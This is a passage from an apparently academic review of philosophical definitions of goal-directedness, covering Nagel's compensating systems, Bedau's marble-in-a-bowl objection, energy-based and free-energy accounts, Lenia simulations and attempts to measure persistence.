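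However, the result depends heavily on which conditions one lists. Andrew Woodfield, a philosopher who wrote a book on teleology in 1976, objected that anyone can make a causal process plastic by describing its start more finely than its end. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, applies this to the damaged rat. The rat has one successful starting state, but it would also reach the food from a state that differs by a single molecule. Counting these separately gives it two successful starts, and varying more molecules gives it as many as one likes. Kodaj replies that the start and the end need descriptions at the same level of detail.

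That blocks the trick but cannot be the whole answer. If we describe the rats molecule by molecule, the healthy rat's seven successful runs also end in seven slightly different states, so neither it nor the damaged rat counts as plastic. The description has to be coarse enough to treat all the feeding rats as being in the same state, and whoever chooses that level of detail is already using an idea of what the goal is.

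The range of conditions matters as much as the level of detail. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, every starting point between 0.1 and 2 leads to the attractor at 1, but only half of those between −2 and 2 do. Whether the system reaches 1 "from nearly anywhere" depends on which starting points are included, and the equation doesn't specify them.

Braithwaite's test also counts inevitable outcomes as goals. An animal eventually dies under every set of field conditions, so V(death) contains them all, and the animal's life is as plastic as possible with respect to death. Sommerhoff's requirement about mismatched pairs would exclude this case, as would a requirement of persistence, the other half of the pattern Russell described.

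Tugby defines a system as persistent with respect to an outcome if, when disturbances within some range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on the way to that outcome. An event counts as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome without those changes. A rat is persistent if it climbs over a hurdle put in its way or takes another passage when the first is blocked. An animal does not persist toward death, because nothing in it compensates for events that would otherwise keep it alive. The marksman has plasticity without persistence. Before he fires, he can adjust for birds of many speeds, but neither he nor the shot can adjust if the bird swerves afterward, whereas a falcon chasing the bird would turn with it.

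### Nagel's system of compensating parts

Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, built his definition around this kind of compensation and described it in terms of a system's parts. He presented it in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it in two lectures in 1977. Besides the system S he needed its environment, a goal state G, and the parts A, B, C and so on whose condition decides whether S is in G. The definition has three steps:

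1. S is in G, and the present states of the parts keep it there.
2. One part changes in a way that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. Nagel called this a primary variation.
3. The other parts change too, so that at a later time S is still in G or on its way back to it.

If this happens for a whole range of primary variations, S is "directively organized" toward G.

Nagel's standard example, which Bedau also uses, was the water in the blood, with G a concentration of about 90 percent. Suppose, with rounder and simpler numbers than real physiology, that a body has 5 kilograms of blood, of which 4.5 are water. Water enters the blood from the gut at 0.1 kilograms an hour, the kidneys remove it at the same rate, and the muscles neither release nor absorb any. The person then drinks a lot, which raises the inflow from the gut to 0.6 kilograms an hour. The drink is a primary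 variation because, if the kidneys and muscles carried on as before, the blood would after an hour hold 5 kilograms of water in a total of 5.5, or 90.9 percent. Instead, the kidneys speed up to 0.4 kilograms an hour and the muscles absorb 0.2, so outflow equals inflow again and the concentration stays at 90 percent.

In a real body the kidneys respond after the concentration has moved a little, so Nagel's third step has to allow for a system that is still returning to its target. The definition can also cover changes outside the body. Hot weather that makes a person sweat is a primary variation in the environment, and including it takes only one more variable.

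Compensation has a limit. If the kidneys can remove at most 0.8 kilograms an hour and the muscles can absorb at most 0.3, the body can compensate for any inflow up to 1.1 kilograms an hour, and above that the blood leaves G. Nagel compared systems by the size of this range, so one can be more directively organized than another. Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Braithwaite, had also concluded that goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

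The definition doesn't specify what makes the parts compensate. An experimenter can give an animal salt or water, watch the concentration return, and identify the goal without knowing what the kidneys do. Nagel held that a part's function is its contribution to some goal of the system, so the function of the kidneys includes keeping the blood at 90 percent water. This account would be circular if one had to know the functions of the parts before identifying the goal. Because one doesn't, one can restate "the kidneys work in order to regulate water" without any word like "goal" or "in order to". Nagel thought the two versions differ only in emphasis.

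Nagel added two restrictions. The goal state must be distinctive of the system, not just a state it happens to be in, which again relies on a prior view of what the system is. The parts must also be able to vary independently of one another. This condition derives from Sommerhoff, and Nagel used it to exclude cases such as a marble settling in a bowl.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the two rivals against which Nagel defended this "system-property" view in 1977. On the intentional view, the basic case of a goal is a person consciously wanting something, and other cases count as goals because they resemble it. Nagel replied that a tadpole turning into a frog involves nothing much like a desire. On the program view, which he associated with the biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, controls it. Nagel objected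 that the knee-jerk reflex would then qualify, and that people judge that an animal has a goal without seeing any program. Okasha accepts the point about the tadpole but not the one about seeing the program, because how people recognize a goal is a different question from what makes something a goal. This distinction weakens Nagel's argument for a definition based on behavior alone. An experimenter might identify the body's goal by watching the blood, even if some internal state is what makes it a goal.

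### Goals that the system fails to reach

All these definitions were modeled on cases of success, such as a target hit, a rat fed, or blood kept at 90 percent water. But a homing missile that follows a decoy into the sea still has the goal of hitting the plane. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that a teleological explanation has to allow for error, since describing a system as having goals presupposes that it might not achieve them. Lowell Nissen, a critic of Nagel and Braithwaite, called accounts like Braithwaite's theories of "trial and success".

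In 1963, Israel Scheffler gave the example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. No chain of events ends with the dog outside, so we can't identify leaving the cave as its goal from what happens alone.

The usual reply is that the dog would have gone out if the door had opened. Allowing such counterfactuals changes the definitions little, because V(G) already contains conditions that never occur, and Sommerhoff's marksman had to be able to hit birds he never met. Nagel likewise held that if more or less water had entered the blood, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have adjusted. Tugby thinks this counterfactual version gives the approach its best chance.

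Nissen gave a counterexample to the test. Suppose the dog is trying to leave and there is a hard frost outside. The door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and stays in. By the test, it was never trying to leave, but in fact it was, until it felt the cold and changed its mind. One could add "provided that its goal does not change", but then the definition of a goal contains the word "goal".

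Tugby compares this with a puzzle from a later debate about properties such as fragility, which also concern what an object would do. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live electric wire attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as anything touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if one touched it, so "live" cannot mean "current would flow on contact". David Lewis proposed asking instead what would happen if something touched the wire and the wire kept, for long enough, the internal property that makes it live. The dog's case can be repaired in a similar way, by asking what it would do if the door opened and its brain stayed in the relevant state for a few more seconds.

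But the repair does not help when the obstacle is outside the animal. If strange shadows always confuse a hunting bird, it never catches its prey, although nothing inside it changes. Woodfield suggested excluding obstacles from the test, but an obstacle is hard to define because the list of possible obstacles has no end. If an obstacle is whatever stops the outcome, the definition amounts to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome.

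These objections show that nobody has defined "goal" in general without using the idea somewhere. They are less serious for the blood example. The kidneys cannot drop one goal for another, as an animal might when it gets cold, and physiologists can state in liters and hours the range over which they compensate. Even when a kidney fails, one can expect a definite answer about what it would do if a surgeon unblocked its artery. Most of the trouble comes from animals that have many goals and switch between them, which are also the cases in which people most want to know what the goal is.

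### One behavior and several possible goals

A definition that allows for failure must specify which goal the system failed to reach. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while the parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, a cuddle or a game, and the crying fits all three.

Scheffler called this "the difficulty of multiple goals". He imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat would presumably have caught a mouse if one had come out, which suggests that its crouching was directed at a mouse. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down, so by the same test its crouching was directed at cream too.

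Sommerhoff's requirement about mismatched pairs offers a partial reply. To catch a mouse, the cat must be in the right place, and if the hole were in another wall it would crouch there instead. It can get to a bowl of cream from anywhere in the room, so the crouching is matched to mice and not to cream. The requirement does not settle whether the cat wants a mouse or just anything small that comes out of the hole, and perhaps for a cat there is no further fact about which it wants.

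The problem also arises for events that accompany the goal. A rat always touches food with its snout before eating, so it touches the food as reliably as it eats it. Kodaj answers that touching the food is plausibly part of the goal, and that one can test whether a separate by-product is the goal by preventing it. If the animal still reaches the end state, the by-product was not the goal.

Biologists use disturbances to identify an organism's goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Other conditions naturally vary with the light, but the philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that experiments with artificial lamps can separate them, and he concluded that the goal is constant light. Wright thought the plankton benefited from a steady oxygen supply, whereas Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.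 In either case, the plankton's movements track light but are useful for another reason, and only a disturbance that changes the light independently of the benefit reveals this.

The method has limits because some accompaniments cannot be removed. The rat's heart beats whenever it eats, and the food always exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the rat. Kodaj proposes to ignore such permanent background conditions, but admits that the exact rule for doing so is far from obvious. He argues that everyone who talks about causes or dispositions has the same problem. When a glass breaks, its fragments also attract one another slightly, yet nobody concludes that fragility is a disposition to produce small gravitational forces.

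In 1984 Douglas Ehring described a harder case, a bird of prey that regularly misses its aim and only wounds its victims. It does this in actual attacks and would do so in others, so by every test so far its goal is to wound. Further experiments might still help identify its goal, such as slowing the prey down or watching whether the bird returns to a wounded animal. However, an observer would think of these experiments only after suspecting that the bird wanted to kill.

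### Goals that nothing could reach

Ehring's bird could have killed something, and the Grail seeker from the previous section might have succeeded in a world that contained a Grail. But someone who tries to build a perpetual motion machine cannot succeed in any physically possible world. V(G) is therefore empty, no design matches the circumstances, and the machine is never in the goal state or on its way there.

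A defender of these definitions can look for a nearby goal that is possible. The inventor finds that a bearing drags and replaces it, then finds that air slows the wheel and encloses it. Each correction makes the wheel run longer, so his behavior is plastic and persistent with respect to a longer run. That describes much of what he does, but it leaves out that he would not be satisfied even with a wheel that ran for ten years. His behavior has a direction but not the end state that the definitions require.

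Frederick Adams and others gave a different reply, adding the condition that a system with a goal must contain an internal representation of it. The inventor has an idea of a wheel that never stops, and this idea determines what he is trying to do even though no such wheel could exist. The representation also determines what the dog, the baby and the bird want, provided that someone can read it. Tugby doubts that this extends to simple machines. Adams took the setting of a thermostat's dial to represent its target temperature, but the ability to represent impossible things seems to be a feature of minds. Saying that a dial has this ability may only be a comparison with minds, and it would bring back the mental notions that Braithwaite and Nagel had hoped to do without.

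### Recent judgments

Nagel himself left open whether the current line between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis, because, he observed, scientists had once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as directed to goals and then stopped when they understood the physics better. Suppes (2012) quotes this observation from Nagel's 1961 book in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*.

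Okasha concludes that attempts to make Nagel's view work "have arguably failed". He argues that no version excludes the marble, picks out one goal for each process, and also explains how a process can have a goal that it misses or that does not exist. His basic objection is that a system's behavior is not enough to determine its goal. He grants that hypothetical behavior may help, but thinks one might as well refer directly to what is inside the system.

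He also doubts that persistence and plasticity describe people well. Some people drop a goal soon after taking it up. When an action fails, they may change the goal or give up instead of trying another way, but they still had a goal. A defender could reply that people who give up no longer have the goal, but that reply works only if the earlier goal can be identified without relying on persistence.

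Okasha raises a wider doubt about whether goal-directedness is a single phenomenon. The growth of a tadpole into a frog, the regrowth of a salamander's leg and the return of a salmon to its home stream each reliably reach their usual end despite disturbances, but understanding how one of them works does not help a biologist understand the others. Experiments in psychology suggest that from an early age people see purposes where there are none. The processes usually called goal-directed may have in common only that they remind people of someone trying to do something. Okasha thinks the best hope for avoiding this conclusion is that they all involve an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end and helps to bring it about. For the tadpole, though, some state of the genome would have to represent the frog, which is controversial.

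That remedy could exclude Nagel's best example. An experimenter can show that the blood returns to 90 percent water, and over what range, whether or not anything in the body represents that number. If nothing does, the regulation of the blood's water content would not be goal-directed by Okasha's criterion, although it has exactly the regularity that led philosophers to call such processes goal-directed.

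Tugby also concludes that the attempt to reduce goals to patterns of behavior faces difficulties, but he suggests that a system's directedness is a real property, as fragility is sometimes taken to be a real property of a glass. This property makes it true that the system would recover from various disturbances. On this proposal, the dog would go through the door because it is directed toward leaving, and it is still directed toward leaving when the door is closed. Tugby acknowledges that impossible goals may defeat this account too. The account also gives no way to discover which goal a system has, so an observer would still have to disturb the system and watch.

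Others think the critics gave up on this account too easily. Kodaj holds that to have a goal is just to have a plastic and persistent disposition to reach a state. The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues also use persistence and plasticity in their work on goals in biology, and treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. On their view, very simple things have goals to a small degree, and McShea's colleague Gunnar Babcock has argued that goals occur throughout the non-living world.

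## The marble in a bowl: the main objection and the attempts to answer it

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed up the side. Few people would say that the marble has a goal, yet by the tests described so far, its behavior is plastic, because it reaches the same place from many starting points, and persistent, because it returns after a push.

The same goes for a pendulum that a gust of wind has set swinging, a compass needle, and a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. Bedau calls such things equilibrium systems, because they settle into a steady state and return to it. The equilibrium problem, as he calls it, is to find a condition that excludes the ones without goals. Excluding all of them would be a mistake, because the water in a mammal's blood also settles into a steady state and is the standard example of something with a goal.

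Bedau's list of equilibrium systems includes one that does not belong, a pendulum without friction. A push would make it swing more widely from then on, so it does not return to its earlier motion. The marble also needs friction to come to rest at the bottom of the bowl, because friction turns the energy of each push into heat. Without it, the marble would roll back and forth forever.

### Nagel's independence condition

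Nagel knew that his definition had this problem. He wrote in 1977 that if restoring an equilibrium were enough, the label "goal-directed" would fit "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous. He therefore required the variables governing the system to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that, within limits, each can have any value at a given moment, whatever values the others have at that moment.

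The marble fails this test if the variables are the push and the force that opposes it. Suppose a finger holds a 10-gram marble 1 centimeter to the side of the lowest point of a round bowl whose curve has a radius of 10 centimeters. Gravity pulls the marble back along the slope with a force of about 0.01 newtons, and the finger has to push just as hard. At 2 centimeters, both forces are about 0.02 newtons. Anyone who knows one force can calculate the other from the laws of mechanics. The water content of the blood doesn't determine in this way how much water the kidneys remove. The laws of physics allow kidneys to remove a lot of water from blood that is already short of it, and a diuretic drug can make them do so.

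Nagel required certain variables to be independent but did not make clear which ones, and Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure". Bedau tried six versions of it, some stronger than anything Nagel proposed, and argued that none works.

### Bedau's six versions

The weakest version requires only that at least two independent variables, of any kind, govern the system. It excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but Bedau points out that slightly more complicated pendulums pass. The bob of his rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature. The bob of his balloon pendulum hangs from a balloon that rises or falls with air pressure, and gravity at the bob weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables. They affect how the bob swings but not where it comes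 to rest. If the band stretches from 1 meter to 1.21 meters, a full swing takes 2.2 seconds instead of 2.0, but the bob still comes to rest directly below its support. Almost every real pendulum has some variable like this, so this version excludes too little.

Under the second version, a goal-directed system needs at least two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and the muscles both restore the water in the blood, whereas only gravity restores the rubber and balloon pendulums. But Bedau hangs a steel bob above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism are independent and both pull the bob back to the lowest point, so this pendulum meets the requirement, though adding a magnet hardly gives it a goal. The requirement also seems to exclude too much, which Bedau does not mention. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with two weighted arms that spin with the engine. When the engine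 speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve. Nagel counted the governor as a clear case of goal-directedness, but the valve is its only means of correction.

One difference between the magnetic pendulum and the body might be that gravity and magnetism do not work together. The third version therefore requires the independent restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes all the pendulums so far, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because in Nagel's simplified account each responds directly only to the concentration of water in the blood and not to the other. If a real body does coordinate them, for example through a hormone, the condition would make the body's goal depend on a detail that nobody had thought relevant. Bedau adds that certain complex equilibrium systems would meet the condition even though they have no goals.

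The fourth version requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring ones, which is how the calculation with the finger and the marble treated Nagel's condition. This excludes the marble and every pendulum, but also nearly everything else. In the previous section's example, a large drink raises the flow of water into the blood to 0.6 kilograms an hour, and the kidneys and muscles together remove 0.6. As long as the body is working, anyone who knows the inflow also knows the outflow, so the two are not independent. A persistent system is one whose corrections match its disturbances, and requiring independence therefore excludes the systems that the definition was meant to capture.

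Woodfield made this criticism, and Nagel answered with the fifth version, which requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example was a governor disconnected from its engine. Any engine speed is then compatible with any spread of the arms, because the machine's construction, not a law of nature, connects the two. The marble was supposed to be different because the laws of motion alone balance the forces on it.

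Bedau replied that the bowl matters as much as the linkage in the steam engine. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a push on the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back. The balance depended on the shape of the bowl, so the marble passes the test and this version excludes too little. Moving the marble from an undamaged bowl to a table has the same effect. This answers an objection Nagel could have made, that shattering the bowl destroys a part while disconnecting the governor leaves both parts whole.

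Another odd consequence of the fifth version is that a steam engine could stop being goal-directed when physicists revised their list of laws, although nothing about the engine had changed. Suppes notes that Nagel's variables are independent if no known law of nature connects them, and Nagel accepted that the condition therefore depends on the state of science. He also granted that if the relation between engine speed and governor were counted among the laws of nature, the engine would no longer be goal-directed.

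The last version, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflection and restoration not be "simple and direct". This seems to exclude the marble, as it should, and it admits the kidneys, a guided missile and a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that he makes increasingly complicated. Its steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole thing hangs from the bob of a second pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the chamber and thus the length of the rubber band. (A balloon would not float without gravity, but the argument does not depend on that.) The connections are now extremely indirect, but Bedau thinks the pendulum is still no more goal-directed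 than a simple one.

This is his least convincing example. Most of the complications have nothing to do with how the bob returns after a push. The traffic changes the length of the band and the waterfall supplies the current, but when the bob moves aside, the magnet still pulls it back directly. To test the condition fairly, the push itself would have to start the long chain of causes. For instance, a sensor could detect when the bob strayed and signal a gate at the waterfall to let through more water, which would strengthen the magnet. But that device measures its own error and uses the measurement to correct it, as the motorized cart in the first section did, and many people would be willing to say that it has a goal.

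Bedau nevertheless concludes that no condition of this kind can work, because making a pendulum more complicated never gives it a goal. The failure of six attempts does not prove that a seventh would fail, though Bedau has offered a general argument elsewhere. The sensor and waterfall examples suggest that how the complications are arranged may matter more than how many there are.

### Feedback and programs

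Tugby describes another way to exclude the marble, by requiring negative feedback and with it something like a detector, which marbles and pendulums lack. Tugby sees negative feedback as a mechanism that satisfies Nagel's formal condition, since it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent of one another under the laws of nature.

This is probably the best of the conditions on mechanism, but it depends on what counts as a detector. The slope under the marble varies with the marble's position, and so does the force the slope produces. To rule out the slope as a detector, one has to define a detector as a separate part that could give a false reading while the rest of the system stayed the same. A faulty position sensor would send the cart to the wrong place, but the bowl has no part that could give a false reading of the marble's position. Defining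 feedback this way excludes the marble, but it also excludes the frog's strike at a fly.

Mayr's program view also excludes the marble, because he did not count processes that reach an end only through physical laws as goal-directed. He called them "teleomatic". Nagel objected that the distinction, applied consistently, would also exclude things Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed, such as a clock. A clock has a kind of program in its gears, but the gears run by physical laws just as the marble does.

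### A benefit to something

Bedau himself thinks that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom does nobody any good, not because of its mechanism. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the steam engine.

He supports this with two cases in which the marble's movement is useful. Suppose an animal has an organ consisting of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and keeps its balance by keeping the object at the bottom. Or suppose people measure how steady various surfaces are by placing a bowl with a marble in it on them. In both cases, the marble rolls exactly as before, but it has acquired a function and become part of a system with goals.

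Bedau argues that the animal and the person matter because they benefit, not because they add complexity. His reason is that a simple equilibrium system can also be part of a complicated solar system, where nothing has a goal.

This requires explaining what it means for one thing to be good for another. For Bedau, the beneficiary must have interests of its own, independent of what anyone else thinks of it, and the thing that is good for it must promote those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant has no attitude toward water. Bedau contrasts the plant with the vortex in a draining bathtub. The vortex needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and vortices do not would take a theory of value, which he does not provide.

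Bedau also considers the objection that his account is circular. If something's good consists in fulfilling its natural purpose, then explaining purpose by the good assumes what it is meant to explain. He answers that we can explain the good in other ways, and that two ideas can help explain each other even if neither can be defined first. The second answer would not satisfy Nagel and Braithwaite, who wanted to explain goals to someone who did not already accept such notions.

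Bedau acknowledges that a benefit is not sufficient for a goal. A river that returns to its bed after every flood may water the trees on its banks. Its return is then plastic, persistent and beneficial, but the river still seems to have no goal. Some further condition has to exclude the river, so requiring a benefit only partly solves the equilibrium problem. Bedau also notes that an actual benefit is not always necessary, because someone may merely have believed or intended that a system would be of value. For example, a torpedo's makers may have been wrong to think that sinking the ship would help them.

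Another problem with the proposal is that if a marble in a bowl can acquire a goal without any change in its motion, no experiment on the motion can reveal whether it has one. An experimenter who gives an animal salt and watches its blood return to 90 percent water would learn what state the body maintains, but would also have to find out who benefits from it to know whether maintaining it is a goal.

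A weaker alternative makes goals depend on human interest, so that the marble lacks a goal because nobody cares where it comes to rest. Bedau objects that, on this view, there would have been no goals before there were people, undiscovered organisms would have none now, and someone who became fascinated by a marble would give it a goal. Okasha suggests that people see goals in whatever reminds them of someone trying to do something. Bedau's objections are less effective against this suggestion, because it concerns why people group together the things they see as having goals. It easily explains why the marble is excluded, since a marble rolling downhill does not look like someone trying to get somewhere. But it gives up the idea that the exclusion marks a real difference between marbles and kidneys.

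Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard of success within the system. They treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's sensing and moving, which link together as means and ends and help maintain that organization. A marble's return to the bottom of the bowl does not help maintain the marble, which would last just as long on the floor, so on this account the marble has no goal. But a torpedo destroys itself when it hits its target, so the account also excludes one of the 1943 paper's main examples, unless the torpedo's goal comes from the people who launched it.

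### A flow of energy

Heylighen keeps the idea that goals are attractors but includes only attractors far from equilibrium. He means thermodynamic equilibrium, which is narrower than the sense in Bedau's phrase. A system in thermodynamic equilibrium has no net flow of energy or matter through it and stays as it is without any supply. When a marble is lifted and released in a bowl, friction turns the energy from the lift into heat as the marble settles, and the marble can then lie at the bottom indefinitely. An animal that stops getting energy soon loses control of its blood, its temperature and everything else that it regulates.

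Heylighen argues that the traditional signs of goal-directedness, including plasticity, persistence and negative feedback, all follow from this definition. A system automatically compensates for any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin of attraction. He also argues that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to arise by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, which then maintain themselves. He uses these networks as an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life.

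The restriction separates the two objects from the first section that both obey dx/dt = x − x³. The bead in syrup slides downhill and stops, and the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it. The motorized cart uses its battery to get back. The 1943 paper drew a similar line between passive and active behavior, but Rosenblueth and Wiener gave it up in 1950 when they allowed that a compass needle can be purposeful. The restriction should require energy for returning to the target, not for staying there, because a cart with a dead battery would still stay at its target if nobody touched it.

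*About the oscillatory possibilities of the dynamical systems* (2009) argues that dynamics gives no reason to distinguish a resting point in thermodynamic equilibrium from one far from it, because both can be stable in the same way. Heylighen's condition therefore adds a fact about energy that the mathematics of attractors leaves out. A definition may use more than one kind of fact, but it needs a reason to do so. Heylighen's reason is that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

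By that standard the condition is too broad. Bedau's bathtub vortex depends on a constant flow of water, and it forms again after someone stirs it. A table-tennis ball can float in the upward stream of air from a hair dryer, and it drifts back to the middle after a gentle nudge. The ball falls when the power goes off, and its floating position is an attractor far from equilibrium. Yet the ball seems no more to have a goal than the marble does, because the stream of air has in effect replaced the bowl. Heylighen could reply that such systems have goals to a slight degree, but then it is unclear why the marble should have none.

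### Creatures without energy

A recent simulation study raises the opposite complaint, that the energy condition excludes too much. It uses Lenia, a simulated grid with wraparound edges, made up of cells that each hold a number between 0 and 1. At every step, a cell's number grows or shrinks by an amount given by a fixed function of the weighted average of the numbers around it. Under some versions of these rules, certain patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they glide across the grid.

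Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, put four of these creatures into worlds with blind regions. A cell near such a region averages only the cells that remain visible. The team ran each creature for 2,000 steps in ten layouts, starting it at the center facing each of 360 directions. One creature, S1s, died when it met the regions. The other three tended to turn away from them or slip along their edges, although nobody had designed them to do so. The researchers named this tendency agnosiophobia, fear of the unknown.

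To see how this worked, they placed a permanent three-by-three-cell blind patch at each point of each creature's body. This is a parameter change in the sense used earlier, because it alters the rule for nearby cells. The team had first measured how much an undisturbed creature's set of cell values varies, and counted a creature as recovered when it returned to that range for several frames. A patch on one side turned the creature toward the other. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the creature lost much of its normal shape. The places where a patch caused the sharpest turns were next to the places where it killed the creature.

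Cool and colleagues explain this by treating each creature as an attractor that includes every position and heading. A disturbed creature returns to its shape but not necessarily to its old direction, which they call partial equifinality. Similarly, a marble pushed at a slant in a long, level gutter returns to the bottom, but at a different place along the gutter. The creatures are more interesting than the marble because their new direction usually takes them away from what disturbed them. Cool and colleagues do not explain why some rules produce this useful response and others, such as those for S1s, do not.

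The paper suggests that a Lenia creature's goal might be to persist as a recognizable pattern. Heylighen's condition would rule this out, because nothing in Lenia corresponds to energy. The paper also suggests that the condition would exclude any system whose use of energy is hidden or unusual, however rich its behavior. It proposes instead to grade all systems, including people, Lenia creatures and the marble, on one scale based on features of their attractors, such as how many ways the system can vary while remaining itself and what happens near the edge of the basin.

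Lenia runs on a computer that uses electricity, but this does not save the energy condition, because the same computer could simulate a marble in a bowl with the same power supply. A better defense of Heylighen is to deny that the creatures have goals. Three of the creatures recovered their shape and avoided harm in many trials, but the two sides disagree about whether that amounts to a goal, and the researchers themselves say only "perhaps". The study therefore challenges the energy condition without refuting it. It does show that a world with very simple rules and no energy can produce recovery far more varied than a marble's.

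### How far ahead a system looks

The free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, provides another way to grade systems. It describes anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as if it had a model of what causes its sensations. If the model gives a sensation o the probability P(o), the surprise of that sensation is −log P(o). A sensation with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, using natural logarithms, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.3. The system's free energy is

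F = D − log P(o)

where D measures how far the system's estimate of the causes is from the best estimate that its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. A system that lowers F is therefore improving its estimates or, by acting, making its sensations less surprising.

A cooling cup of tea fits this description in a minimal way. It loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. If tea at 80 degrees Celsius in a room at 20 degrees takes 20 minutes to reach 50 degrees, it takes another 20 minutes to reach 35 degrees. If someone reheats it, it cools to 20 degrees again, just as the marble returns to the bottom. Its next temperature depends only on its present temperature and the room's.

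A person who finds the tea too hot can consider what would happen if she added milk or took a small sip to test it. The theory represents this with a second quantity, expected free energy, which is roughly how bad the expected outcome of an action is, minus the information the action should bring. The risk of scalding her tongue raises it, and the chance to learn the temperature lowers it. Some philosophers have proposed that this ability to compare possible futures separates full agents from tea, the weather and evolution, which reach or approach end states without any model of what their own actions would lead to. These philosophers still consider the tea goal-directed, but in a much simpler way.

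The 1943 paper had already ranked systems by how far they predict, with the cat above the amoeba. The newer scale has a formula, but it is hard to apply to the cases that started the debate. The kidneys respond to the current amount of water in the blood, so on this scale they seem to belong with the tea, whereas most writers in this debate wanted to put them with the cat. It is also unclear when a system really has a model. The theory can describe a teacup as if it had one, and some philosophers who use the theory caution against reading its models as literal descriptions of the systems.

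### Accepting the marble

The remaining answer is to accept that the marble has a goal, or something close to one. Tugby wonders why more defenders of the cybernetic view have not done this, since Braithwaite and Nagel thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The marble would have a little of it, because it returns to the bottom only if it stays in the bowl, and a homing missile would have much more.

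Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents because it bears on the safety of powerful AI, accepts the marble as an optimizing system in *Defining optimization*. Optimizing systems push the world toward some outcome, and the group observes that most attempts to define them include anything that moves toward an attractor. Alex Flint's definition, for example, includes a ball in a valley. Dovetail reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class. In its view, people hesitate over the marble because they expect optimization to be surprising or impressive, and a marble rolling downhill is neither.

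A definition that counts the marble as an optimizer need not count everything as one. Dovetail also discusses a bottle of water with its cap on. The cap greatly reduces the number of places where the water could end up, but the group would not normally call a cap, or a capped bottle standing still, an optimizer. The difference is that a marble moved up the side of the bowl returns to the bottom, while spilled water does not return to the bottle.

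The group also raises the difficulty that many physical systems, given enough time, pass through all their possible states, so no outcome is final. The molecules of a bowl at room temperature could in principle all push the same way and throw the marble out. Raising a 10-gram marble 5 centimeters to the rim takes about a billion billion times the typical energy of one molecule's motion, so nobody will ever see this happen. Still, "ends at the bottom" is true only for a certain stretch of time, however long. Dovetail infers that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path.

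Bedau had two objections to calling the marble goal-directed. One, taken from Nagel, was that a word is useless if it applies to nearly everything. This objection is weaker if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Everything has a temperature, but the concept is still useful because temperatures differ. The comparison holds only if there is a way to measure how goal-directed something is, and the size of the basin is not a good measure. A boulder in a wide valley returns to the bottom from kilometers away, but it is not more goal-directed than a kidney.

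Bedau's other objection is that the definition gives malfunctioning systems the wrong goals. Suppose disease makes a person's kidneys keep the blood at 93 percent water and defend that level against every disturbance. The body's goal would then be 93 percent, although a doctor would say that the body is failing to reach 90. Anyone who accepts that the marble has a goal has to accept this too. A goal of 93 percent correctly predicts what the body will do, but it leaves out the sense in which the kidneys are doing something wrong. Bedau would say that this sense made the concept worth having.

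If the marble is slightly goal-directed, what it lacks is clearest when someone changes its surroundings instead of pushing it. If someone glues a low ridge across the side of the bowl, a marble released above the ridge rolls down and stops against it, as James's iron filings stop against the card, and stays there however close the bottom is. By contrast, if the muscles stop absorbing water, the kidneys can remove more, up to their limit, and the blood still returns to 90 percent water.

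## Measuring goal-directedness in a bacterium

Calling goal-directedness a matter of degree is useful only if someone can measure the degree. Lee and McShea (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Philosophers had not agreed on necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal, so Lee and McShea set that question aside and measured the persistence and plasticity of systems that nearly everyone agrees have goals. They hoped the results would eventually help with the definition too.

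### Persistence as doing better than chance

Suppose something moves in steps toward a known goal. If G of its N moves bring it closer, the simplest measure of persistence is G/N. But something that wanders at random along a line also gets closer about half the time. Lee and McShea therefore correct for chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

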